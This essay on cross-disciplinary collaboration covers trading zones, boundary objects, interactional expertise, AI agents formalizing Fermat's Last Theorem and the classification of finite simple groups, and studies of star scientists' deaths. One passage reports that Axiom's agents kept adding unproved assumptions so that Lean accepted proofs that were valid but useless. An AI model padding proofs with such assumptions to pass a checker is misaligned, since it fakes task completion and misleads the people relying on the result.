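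The theorist Julian Schwinger gradually adopted the engineers' trick of using an equivalent circuit, a simple imaginary circuit that gives the same output as a complicated device. A battery is a familiar example. An engineer can treat it as a constant voltage E behind a resistance R, so that the voltage at its terminals when a current I flows is

V = E − IR

If the battery gives 12 volts with no current and 10 volts at 2 amps, its internal resistance R must be 1 ohm. The engineer can then predict about 9 volts at 3 amps without knowing the chemistry.

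The laboratory worked out equivalent circuits for microwave components, and engineers could use them with ordinary algebra. Galison insists that this wasn't translation, since neither side already had words for the new components or calculations. After the war the pidgin became a creole, in that students could learn microwave electronics as a subject in its own right, without starting from either radio engineering or field theory.

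Galison presents radar as a case of local coordination without full agreement, and it probably was for an engineer who looked up a circuit. But Schwinger learned much more than a shared vocabulary. After the war he worked on the quantum theory of light and electrons, where nobody could calculate what happens at arbitrarily high energies. He handled this as a radio engineer would, by keeping what experimenters could measure and summarizing the remaining details in a few parameters. He credited the radar work for this approach. The shared language worked partly because he had learned to think like an engineer.

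The designers of the first hydrogen bomb created another trading zone, which Galison describes in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*. A neutron inside a bomb may bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed by it, or split it and release more neutrons. Physicists knew the probability of each event but couldn't solve the equations for the whole chain. So they had a computer follow one imaginary neutron at a time, using random numbers to decide what happened at each collision, and then counted the results. They called this the Monte Carlo method, after the casino.

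Two of its inventors, Stanislaw Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis, explained it using solitaire. Calculating the chance of winning is hopeless, but anyone can play many games and count the wins. If the true chance is p and the computer plays N games, the typical error is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

If players win a game 30 percent of the time, an estimate of that rate from 10,000 games is typically within about half a percentage point of the true value. Halving the error takes four times as many games, so people in every field that used the method wanted ways to get better estimates from fewer runs.

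They disagreed about what the method was:

| Who | What they thought Monte Carlo was |
|---|---|
| Statisticians | A kind of sampling they already knew |
| Numerical analysts | One more tool for solving hard equations |
| Gilbert King, an industrial chemist | A more direct picture of nature than any equation, because nature is random |
| John Hammersley and Keith Morton, applied mathematicians | A last resort, to use as little as possible |

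They still went to the same conferences and exchanged techniques, and by the 1960s Monte Carlo had its own experts and journals. In Galison's words, "practice proceeded while interpretation collapsed". This is good evidence that specialists can share a method without agreeing on what it means. But the field also depended on people such as John von Neumann, who moved easily between bombs, weather and fluid flow and could see that one method suited them all.

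Predicting when a trading zone will work is harder. Galison points out that many pidgins die out, and that "neutronics", a field some scientists hoped to build from nuclear physics, engineering and health physics after 1945, more or less vanished. He has no general answer for why some attempts succeed and others don't. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) complain in *Expertise Revisited I* that other researchers often use "trading zone" as if it explained communication between fields, without examining how the communication works. Galison has the same complaint about the word "interdisciplinary".

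### A museum full of birds

Groups can also cooperate for years without developing a new language. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, from 1907 to 1939. Its director needed animals that were useful for answering scientific questions, but depended on a patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers, who all had their own reasons for taking part.

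The museum relied partly on standard collecting methods and partly on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which several groups can use for different purposes while still recognizing them as the same thing. A dead bird might be a day's pay to a trapper, a piece of California's disappearing wildlife to an amateur and evidence about evolution to a zoologist. The label on the bird lets all three agree on which bird they mean.

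Star and Griesemer distinguish four kinds of boundary object:

- Repositories are ordered collections, such as drawers of specimens, from which each group takes what it needs.
- Ideal types are simplified descriptions, such as a drawing of a typical sparrow, that don't match any one case exactly.
- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. Two maps of California can have the same border while one shows campsites and the other shows zones of vegetation.
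- Standardized forms make sure that different people record the same information in the same way.

A collector could fill in a form correctly without knowing any evolutionary theory, much as a genome centre could submit a sequence in the agreed format without knowing who would use it. But whoever designed the form had to know which details zoologists would want and how much paperwork a trapper would put up with.

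Star later objected, in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, that people who borrow the concept mostly notice that an object can mean different things to different groups, and neglect how the groups move back and forth between a loose common version and more precise versions of their own. After observing one collaboration for a year, Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, questioned the assumption that everything passing between groups is a boundary object. A rough sketch that two teams keep redrawing because they can't agree what to build isn't much like a settled form. New research produces plenty of such sketches, so the museum may be a better guide to established routines than to how groups set them up.

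### Talking physics without doing physics

Collins and Evans think specialists often need a deeper understanding of each other. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language without that ability. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with the field's specialists. Collins began immersing himself among gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and towards the end of the decade he found he could join in their technical conversations.

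In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build huge gravitational-wave detectors. A wave changes a detector's length L by a tiny amount ΔL, and physicists measure its strength as

h = ΔL / L

LIGO's prototype had arms 40 metres long, and the full detectors would have arms of 4 kilometres. Barish said the prototype had already reduced the disturbances in ΔL, the change in arm length, far enough. He argued that making the arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity, so the project didn't need more basic research on noise first.

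Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", meaning that it reused its laser light to strengthen the beam. Barish said it hadn't, although the full detectors would need more light. Collins then asked whether that arrangement could bring new kinds of noise. "Of course," Barish replied, though he expected tedious technical problems but no fundamental obstacle.

This was a sensible question about a possible gap in the argument, even though Collins couldn't have built either detector. The doubt came partly from the criticisms of a disaffected LIGO scientist, but Collins understood it well enough to press it. He had less success when he later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself. He ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and in his paper with Evans, he calls the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

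Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game adapted from Alan Turing's test for machines. Judges who belong to a group compare answers from a real member with answers from someone pretending to be one. After nearly a decade of immersion among the physicists, Collins passed as one of them. The organizers banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They also removed obvious signs of style from the answers, so the judges had to concentrate on the technical content. The result shows that he could discuss the physics convincingly, but not that he could have found an error in a calculation.

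Collins and Evans began their own experiments in 2004 with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. A colour-blind person grows up surrounded by other people's talk about colour, whereas few people with ordinary vision spend years listening to the colour-blind. If hearing such talk is enough, colour-blind people should be better at passing as people with ordinary vision than the other way round. Collins and Evans later tested people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting to find the limit of what talk could teach, and were surprised when they didn't. Most of their results compare the success rates of groups, so they provide little evidence of how well any individual understands a practice.

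The idea grew partly out of a debate about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers can't be intelligent because they don't have bodies. Collins replied in the 1990s that the real obstacle was that nobody could socialize a computer, or bring it up as a member of a human community. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, challenge this position. A current model could probably answer the questions that Collins answered, under the same rules. Collins and Evans could reply that they never defined interactional expertise as passing the test, and that by "language" they mean a social practice people learn by talking with specialists. But then Collins's passing the test would also be weaker evidence of his own understanding.

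### What do project directors know?

Directors of large scientific projects have to make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the researchers have to respect those decisions. Collins and Gary Sanders discussed how this is possible in interviews with two directors. According to the summary in Cardiff University's *Publications*, the directors relied on interactional expertise and "referred expertise", which is experience of technical work in another field.

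Drexler's plant manager, then, may have to follow an argument between two chemists and notice when one has avoided the question, but doesn't have to be a better chemist than they are. Two interviews can't show how common such knowledge is among directors, or whether directors without it do worse. Collins and Evans also say they aren't sure how much of a director's ability is interactional expertise and how much comes from the earlier technical career.

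Critics question whether anyone learns a specialty from talk alone. Collins (2004) argues in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but that an individual member can learn it without such a body. The philosopher Evan Selinger replied that bodies matter when people first acquire language, and challenged Collins to explain how something without a body could become fluent. Collins and Evans accept that the effect of talk alone is hard to test, because people who spend years talking to specialists usually also spend years watching them work.

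Others think the category is too broad. *On interactional expertise* objects that it puts activists, critics, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. Collins and Evans have since extended it to explain how men and women understand each other's lives, and acknowledge that it could end up covering nearly all of language. If it did, it wouldn't help anyone decide who should run a telescope project.

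### Forced or free, merged or separate

Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman have tried to fit these ideas together. They classify trading zones by whether people cooperate freely or under compulsion, and by whether their cultures merge or stay separate. The scheme allows four combinations, which everyday and scientific examples can illustrate:

| | Cultures merge | Cultures stay separate |
|---|---|---|
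| **People cooperate freely** | Biologists and chemists create biochemistry | Amateur collectors supply a museum |
| **People cooperate under compulsion** | A firm buys another and makes its staff adopt the buyer's methods | A government orders two rival laboratories to share their data |

Only the free merging of cultures produces the kind of new language community that people usually mean by a "trading zone." A collaboration can also change type. For example, the war forced physicists and radio engineers to work together as separate groups, but some of their students later chose careers in microwave electronics.

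The scheme is useful mainly because it keeps people from assuming that every collaboration is a step toward merging the fields. The museum's trappers, for example, were not becoming zoologists. But the scheme doesn't specify how much the people in each type of collaboration must understand, and Galison disagrees with Collins and Evans about that.

### Who has to understand whom?

Galison thinks the strength of a trading zone is that its members can leave so much out. He regards interactional expertise as a special case, in which an outsider has learned the simplified way that physicists talk when they aren't calculating. Collins and Evans think that specialists who don't do each other's jobs can coordinate complicated work only if they understand each other's practices. Fixed routines may not require this understanding, but Collins and Evans say, without giving figures, that coordinating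 people by routine alone works much less often than researchers once thought.

In these cases, how well specialists needed to understand each other's fields depended on the work. People can use a form, a handbook or a set of rules with very little understanding of the other field, but creating one took people like Schwinger, or Bjorken and Drell, who understood more than its users would need to. People may also develop a shared language and a deeper understanding at the same time. On BioBike, an online computing system for biologists, programmers and biologists kept adding terms to a programming language that they also used in conversation, and gradually learned to talk about each other's subjects.

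A Japanese steel company needed even fewer people who understood both sides when it transferred its technology to a company in Brazil. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three interpreters who had supported the transfer for more than 30 years. They had to know steel-making well enough to discuss it, and they had learned it close to the furnaces as well as from conversation. Ribeiro argues that the language barrier helped, because it kept Japanese and Brazilian steelmakers from directly confronting each other's conflicting ideas and customs. The interpreters could smooth over these conflicts because they understood both sides, but the steelmakers who relied on them would have had trouble noticing an interpreter's mistakes.

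## Can computer-checked proof replace mathematicians' shared understanding?

Mathematicians working on the same theorem usually speak the same technical language, but a proof can still be too long for any one of them to check. The longest proof they have written is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and for every rotation there is one that undoes it. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into simple groups, much as they break whole numbers down into primes.

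The classification theorem sorts all the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Much of the difficulty lies in proving that this list is complete. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. One person checking ten pages a day would need over four years to get through it.

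### Who knows that the list is complete?

Mathematicians could share the work because the proof splits into cases. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group outside the simplest family has an even number of elements. Each of these groups therefore contains an involution, a transformation that returns you to the start if you do it twice. Richard Brauer had proposed studying the elements that commute with an involution, meaning that it doesn't matter which you do first. These elements form a smaller group that limits what the whole group can be, so different people could work on different kinds of smaller group.

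In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for the classification, which listed what had to be proved but gave mathematicians no way to check whether they had proved it. He announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* that the case of the "quasithin" groups still had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed 1,221 pages to fill in 2004. A further correction followed in 2008.

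The philosopher Habgood-Coote argues in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour* that a group can know the answer to a question because its members know parts of it, as long as the group can act on the whole answer. The classification seems to fit this account well, since specialists know different cases and any group theorist can use the list. But on this view, group theorists probably didn't know in 1990 that the list was complete, however sure they felt, because nobody had a full proof of the quasithin case.

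*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2021) argues that any good account of how mathematicians know the classification of finite simple groups has to be social. Group theorists depend on one another for this knowledge, as physicists at CERN do, and some of the people they depend on are getting old. A few group theorists have been rewriting the whole proof for later generations, but *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that they were only partway through.

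### Letting a program check the steps

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Each lemma, or intermediate result, lists its assumptions and its conclusion, and anyone can use it by naming it and proving that the assumptions hold in the new case. A small program called the kernel then checks that the whole proof follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same checks whether a professor, a student or a search program wrote the proof, so contributors can build on each other's lemmas without understanding them or trusting their authors.

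The teams behind Mars Climate Orbiter also had a precise interface, but nothing stopped a program from violating it. Lean rejects any proof that uses a lemma where its assumptions don't hold. People still have to trust Lean's kernel, which has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

Writing the proofs used to be very slow because human authors skip steps that seem obvious, and Lean requires every step. Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* describes how Georges Gonthier's team spent more than six years using a different proof assistant to formalize Feit and Thompson's theorem, whose original proof is 255 pages long. At that rate, formalizing the whole classification would have taken about 350 years, although much of the team's work would not have needed repeating. In 2024, a contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of Lean users' discussions, called the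 task hopeless for humans and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

### Twenty-two million questions

The Equational Theories Project tried this way of working on a problem with millions of small parts. The problem concerns operations that combine any two elements of a set into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. The project set out to determine whether each of the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times implies each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

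We can answer one of these questions with rock, paper, scissors. Let x ⋄ y be whichever of the two wins, and let x ⋄ x be x. The order makes no difference, so x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x always holds. But (rock ⋄ paper) ⋄ scissors is scissors, while rock ⋄ (paper ⋄ scissors) is rock. So the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, which says that the brackets don't matter.

In earlier online mathematics collaborations, human moderators reviewed and combined the contributions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that moderators could not have handled over twenty million statements, so contributors had to submit their proofs in Lean. The project began in September 2024 and had answered every question by April 2025.

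About 37 percent of the implications were true. Only 10,657 of these needed their own proof, because the rest followed by symmetry or by chaining (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by applying logical rules, could very quickly find enough proofs to cover all the true implications. Computers also disproved many of the false ones by trying small multiplication tables. People invented more elaborate counterexamples for the others and often turned their ideas into programs. Perhaps two dozen each needed a delicate construction, and the hardest took several months and 4,000 lines of Lean. None of the main techniques that Bolan and colleagues list relies on a language model.

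A program that tries out multiplication tables can't do other kinds of work, but here such programs contributed a large share of a research result, and nobody had to adapt the programs' work to fit the rest. This is better evidence than anything in genomics or physics that organization can integrate the work of parts that have no general intelligence. However, the organizers chose the problem partly because it suited crowds and computers. Unlike most research problems, it was already divided into yes-or-no questions.

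### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap in it. He spent about a year repairing the proof, partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a complete proof in Lean. Dozens of agents running its language model Claude wrote it in 11 days, following a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument. They used 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the agents, occasionally instructing them on what to prove soon.

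The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group had built at Columbia University. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. The Atlas missile programme had recovered similarly, by keeping better records of what everyone was building.

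*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run two months later, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. But the researchers gave them much more to start with: the theorem, 59 milestones on the way to it, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Choosing the milestones is a large part of planning a proof, as it was for Gorenstein, so the first run is better evidence that agents can plan. The agents in that run had a published argument to follow, but they split many of its statements into smaller ones themselves.

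### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof proves the statement in the code, which may not be the statement people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. A careless author might state the theorem for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it and the author would probably notice the mistake.

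A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone added the assumption that a, b and c are all odd. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is even and cⁿ is odd, so they can't be equal, and Lean would accept this two-line proof of "Fermat's Last Theorem". Anthropic guarded against such mistakes by using a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check.

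The classification has a much longer statement because it has to define every group on the list. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. In November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That reasoning holds for many mistakes. If the entry for the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing and the theorem would be false. A definition that was too broad would be harder to notice, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

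### The classification in 24 days

Axiom Math, an AI company, formalized the classification in October 2026. Its staff mapped out 108 milestones and about 380 tasks from the published literature. Dozens of agents then claimed tasks, split them up, wrote proofs and reviewed the results, producing 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

In the early days, the agents' proofs were often valid but useless. 机器之心 reports that the agents kept adding unproved assumptions. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on those assumptions. On 13 October the agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone task. The remaining problems contained too many smaller ones, so the staff divided them again and made the agents explain how the smaller results would combine into the one they needed.

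Lean exposed mistakes that human readers had missed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports 96 minor errors in 47 published papers and says that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work. The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important tool in the classification. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always produces groups in the same family, but an agent found a case where it doesn't. The theorem is true (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*), but mathematicians had relied on a faulty proof of it for 40 years.

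Axiom still needed another proof after the fault was found, so it consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the group theorists who had been rewriting the classification. The key idea came from a theory Solomon had published in 1976. The agents then proved a new theorem that completed the argument, though Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need it. The agents might have found Solomon's theory in the library without help, but in this case the repair involved people who had spent their careers on the subject.

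Checking replaced trust in the individual steps in all four projects, while people or published work supplied much of the rest:

| Project | Definitions | Plan | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equational Theories Project | People | People, who added methods as they went along | People, automated provers and search programs |
| Fermat, September | Mathlib for the theorem itself, agents for many intermediate concepts | A published proof, which agents divided further, with hints from one researcher | Agents |
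| Fermat, November | Supplied by the researchers | 59 milestones from the researchers, with a lead agent assigning the work | Agents, starting with 47 proved lemmas |
| Classification | Mostly a library that AI wrote | Published proofs and a map by Axiom's staff, who changed the tasks along the way | Agents, with earlier formal work and expert advice on one gap |

People also decided in every case that the theorem was worth proving.

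### What is a proof worth if nobody reads it?

Habgood-Coote's account doesn't fit the new proof very well. Nobody has read most of its 43.1 million lines, so the mathematicians don't each know a part of it. They can still know that the theorem is true by relying on the kernel, much as a member of CMS relies on the Z test, provided somebody has good reason to trust the definitions.

Mathematicians may value a proof more for the understanding it gives them than for showing that a theorem is true. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) point out that hardly anyone seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem. They want formal proofs that help people generalize results, find connections between fields and improve the concepts they use. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a result about packing spheres, the mathematicians already working on the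 formalization found it easier to start again than to clean up the company's code, though they still used a lot of help from AI.

Correctness matters more when a result is new. Avigad and colleagues accept that there is little doubt about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, but find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Computer checking can therefore establish a theorem that hardly anyone understands. Mathematicians can use such a theorem in their own proofs but can't learn much from it about what to try next. Buzzard is continuing his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows a more modern proof.

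## How much do research teams depend on star scientists and generalists?

Jim Kent assembled the public genome draft in about four weeks, and Axiom's agents repaired a proof with an idea that Ronald Solomon had published 50 years earlier. Nobody can rerun history to see who else would have done this work, so these cases don't show that either person was indispensable. Comparing more and less successful teams doesn't show how much one person matters either, because able scientists tend to choose each other as colleagues. Some economists have therefore studied what happens to a scientist's coauthors after the scientist dies suddenly, since nobody chose the death or could prepare for it.

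### After a sudden death

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession. Each had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, or had won major awards earlier in their career. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. Those 112 had published an average of 140 papers and had an average of 47 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools.

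A scientist's output changes with age, so the economists needed a comparison group. They matched almost all of the 5,267 coauthors with scientists who were at a similar career stage, had similar publication records, and had worked with a star who was still alive. They gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

Their model estimates a coefficient β for the effect of a star's death on coauthors' output, and the proportional change in output is e^β − 1. For all papers, β was −0.086, a fall of 8.2 percent. Some of that fall was inevitable, because nobody could write new papers with the dead star. But when they counted only papers written without the star, β was still −0.054, a fall of 5.3 percent. The loss became statistically clear after three or four years, and the coauthors didn't recover.

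Few of these coauthors lost a member of their current team. On average, more than nine years had passed since their last paper with the star, and about three quarters had written only one or two such papers. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when researchers lose a colleague in the same field than when they lose an essential team member.

The economists tested several explanations. If current projects had suffered because the star's skills were missing, the closest and most recent collaborators should have lost the most. They lost slightly more, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. The star's influence over funding didn't seem to matter much either. Coauthors lost no more when the star had recently sat on a grant-review panel for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, and former trainees lost no more than others.

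Shared subject matter seemed to make a bigger difference. The paper's coefficients imply a fall of about 17 percent for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6.5 percent for the rest. Coauthors of the most heavily cited stars also lost more, though both differences are of borderline statistical significance. Coauthors of the best-funded stars didn't lose more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, but they call their case circumstantial.

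A newer study, *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026), suggests that colleagues in distant fields affect how many papers a scientist publishes but not how good they are. It examined what happened to coauthors after 63 scientists died unexpectedly, using the journals they published in to measure how far apart their fields were. The quality of coauthors' work fell only when their field was close to the dead scientist's. The number of papers fell for coauthors in both close and distant fields, and fell least for those in between.

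Si and Wang explain this with two kinds of help. Close colleagues pass on know-how, while distant ones supply skills that are hard to replace. In a simple version of their model, with d running from 0 for identical fields to 1 for the most distant, the loss is

L(d) = (1 − d)² + d²

This gives 1 at either end and 0.5 in the middle. The result for distant colleagues is less secure because one check gave a positive effect for them, which Si and Wang attribute to the statistical method.

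### Outsiders move in

A star's death can harm coauthors without harming the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after an illness. They defined each area narrowly, using a program to find articles similar in content to one of the star's recent papers. For a 1998 paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, the program found 72 related articles.

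After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the star's area and everyone else published 8.6 percent more, compared with similar areas whose stars were still alive. Collaborators had written about 11 percent of the papers, so an area that would have produced 100 papers a year would lose about two of theirs and gain nearly eight from other people. The study's direct estimate is that total output rose 5.2 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

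Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the area before. They worked on its central topics but rarely built on the star's papers. Their contributions were especially likely to become highly cited, but didn't usually overturn what the field believed.

Hardly any of the 452 stars had the formal power to keep newcomers out. In the five years before they died, only three had sat on NIH grant panels and another three had edited journals. The newcomers mostly entered areas that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, so Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging such a person had put them off.

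These results weaken the case that a field needs its star. They don't show that science as a whole gained, since the newcomers might have done equally good work elsewhere. The newcomers were also mostly established researchers, so several able people took the place of one.

### Scientists who help their colleagues

A scientist's productivity may not match their contribution to other people's work. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, separated output from helpfulness in a study of 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. Scientists counted as productive if they had ever been in the top 5 percent for a year's publications and citations, and as helpful if they had ever been in the top 20 percent for acknowledgments in *The Journal of Immunology*. In 1995, three acknowledgments were enough to qualify as helpful.

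Oettl matched each of the dead scientists with a living one. The raw averages show why the comparison is necessary:

| Scientist who died | Number | Change in their coauthors' yearly output | Change for coauthors of the living match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | +2.99 | +5.68 | −2.69 |
| Helpful only | 28 | +2.87 | +3.72 | −0.85 |
| Productive only | 17 | +4.23 | +2.47 | +1.76 |
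| Neither | 69 | +4.48 | +3.58 | +0.90 |

Output here means papers written without the scientist in question, weighted by journal. It rose in every group, so losing a colleague would have appeared harmless in a simple before-and-after comparison.

Oettl then adjusted for career stage and other differences, and compared each group with scientists who had been neither productive nor helpful. Relative to that baseline, coauthors' output fell by 16 percent after the death of a scientist who had been both productive and helpful, and by 14 percent after the death of one who had been only helpful. These coauthors published as many papers as before, but in less prominent journals and with fewer citations. The deaths of scientists who had been only productive had no clear effect. Losing someone who gave advice and criticism did more damage than losing someone who supplied materials or technical help.

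This is good evidence that scientists use one another's judgement, though 17 people is a small group for a claim about productive scientists who don't help. Oettl acknowledges that authors may also thank people because they are influential.

Studies of whole departments have found weaker effects. Oettl mentions work by Fabian Waldinger that found no effect on scientists in Nazi Germany when colleagues in their department lost their jobs. *Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014) found that hiring a star didn't raise the overall output of the people already in the department. The main benefit of the hire was that the department recruited better scientists afterwards. Departments may be the wrong unit to study, since people in the same department often work on unrelated problems.

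### One broad mind or several narrow ones?

A team can cover several fields by recruiting a specialist in each, or by including people who know more than one. The economist Benjamin Jones argued that specialists have largely replaced generalists because there is now too much for anyone to learn. Researchers can use patents to test whether teams lose anything from this shift.

Melero and Palomeras, in *The Renaissance of the Renaissance Man?* (2012), studied 39,894 teams that patented electrical and electronic inventions in the United States between 1985 and 1999. They used each inventor's earlier patents to see which fields that person had worked in. Three invented teams show the difference they were interested in:

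| Team of three | Fields the team covers | Average number of fields per member |
|---|---|---|
| Each member knows a different field | 3 | 1 |
| One knows all three, the others one each | 3 | 1.67 |
| Everyone knows all three | 3 | 3 |

Melero and Palomeras found that, among teams that covered the same number of fields and had similar experience, those whose individual members had worked in more fields produced patents that later inventors cited more. Each additional field per member was associated with 2.4 percent more citations. After they accounted for the breadth of individual members, the number of fields the team covered made no clear difference. Teams in which one or two people had far more experience than the others did slightly worse, which counts against the idea that an invention needs one star.

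Generalists might help by thinking of more original combinations. To test this, Melero and Palomeras scored a patent as more original if it cited earlier patents from a wider range of fields. Originality accounted for only about a tenth of the benefit, so they suspect that generalists mainly help people understand each other, settle disagreements and notice when someone isn't doing their share. That is plausible, but the study couldn't observe this because patents don't record conversations.

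The measured benefit is also modest, and it may reflect firms giving their broadest inventors the most promising projects. The two measures of breadth are so closely correlated (0.87) that their effects are hard to separate. Because the study used averages, it can't show whether one generalist is enough.

Melero and Palomeras don't expect generalists to help every team. They suggest that an airline's cabin crew might do better with specialists, because its members' skills fit together in a standard way. In the published version, *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (2015), they limit their claim to uncertain work where nobody has yet established how to combine the knowledge. This agrees with Colfer and Baldwin's view that new work needs more conversation than familiar work.

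### When a games console replaced a specialist

A new tool can change which experts a team needs. In late 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console. Hackers soon found out how to connect it to ordinary computers, so researchers who had never been able to afford motion sensing now could.

Florenta Teodoridis used this event to study how research teams form. According to *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, the fall in cost reduced the need for specialists in motion sensing and brought in specialists from other areas, who worked with generalists. For example, a doctor who wanted to measure how patients walk might have needed an expert in motion sensing before the Kinect. Afterwards, a researcher who knew something about both computing and medicine might have been enough.

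Teodoridis says in *Stop underestimating the role of generalists in innovation* (Fortune, 2021) that teams with both generalists and specialists responded to new technology with the most research, on the widest range of topics. To account for the possibility that generalists were simply better scientists, *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge* (Nagle and Teodoridis, 2020) compared researchers of similar measured ability after the Kinect motion sensor arrived. Those with broader experience were more successful at using the new knowledge.

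The Kinect could do the work of motion-sensing specialists only because other specialists had built their knowledge into it, much as surveyors had built theirs into the navigators' charts. Someone still had to see how the sensor could be used in a field its designers hadn't considered. But the Kinect is only one device, and an unusually cheap and convenient one. A tool that takes years to master might make specialists more valuable.

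### Who does the thinking in a large team?

Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann analysed statements of who did what in 12,964 articles and found that scientists in larger teams tended to do a narrower share of the work (*Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams*, 2020). Many teams seemed to ignore authorship guidelines that require every author to do both practical and conceptual work. Some authors therefore contributed experiments or data without helping to decide what the study was about.

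Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied how many members of a team take a leading role. They trained a program on authors' reports of their own contributions, then used it to estimate who had led the work on millions of other papers. Teams with a few leaders and many supporting members produced less novel research than flatter teams and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers attracted more citations at first but had less influence in the long run.

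That suggests having several people think about the whole problem helps a team produce new ideas. But a team with a well-understood job may sensibly choose a hierarchy, and its work would look less novel however it was organized.

### Would somebody else have found it?

If scientists often make the same discovery independently, science may not need any particular one of them. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and four observers reported sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas thought such discoveries became almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge was available.

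The sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that nearly every discovery would be made more than once if scientists didn't abandon their work on hearing that somebody else had finished first. He still thought geniuses mattered, because one great scientist makes discoveries that would otherwise take many scientists to make.

A list of repeated discoveries can't show how many other discoveries would never have been made without their original discoverers, or how long the world would have waited for the rest. Grete Hermann found a flaw in von Neumann's proof, for example, and John Bell didn't find it until 29 years later.

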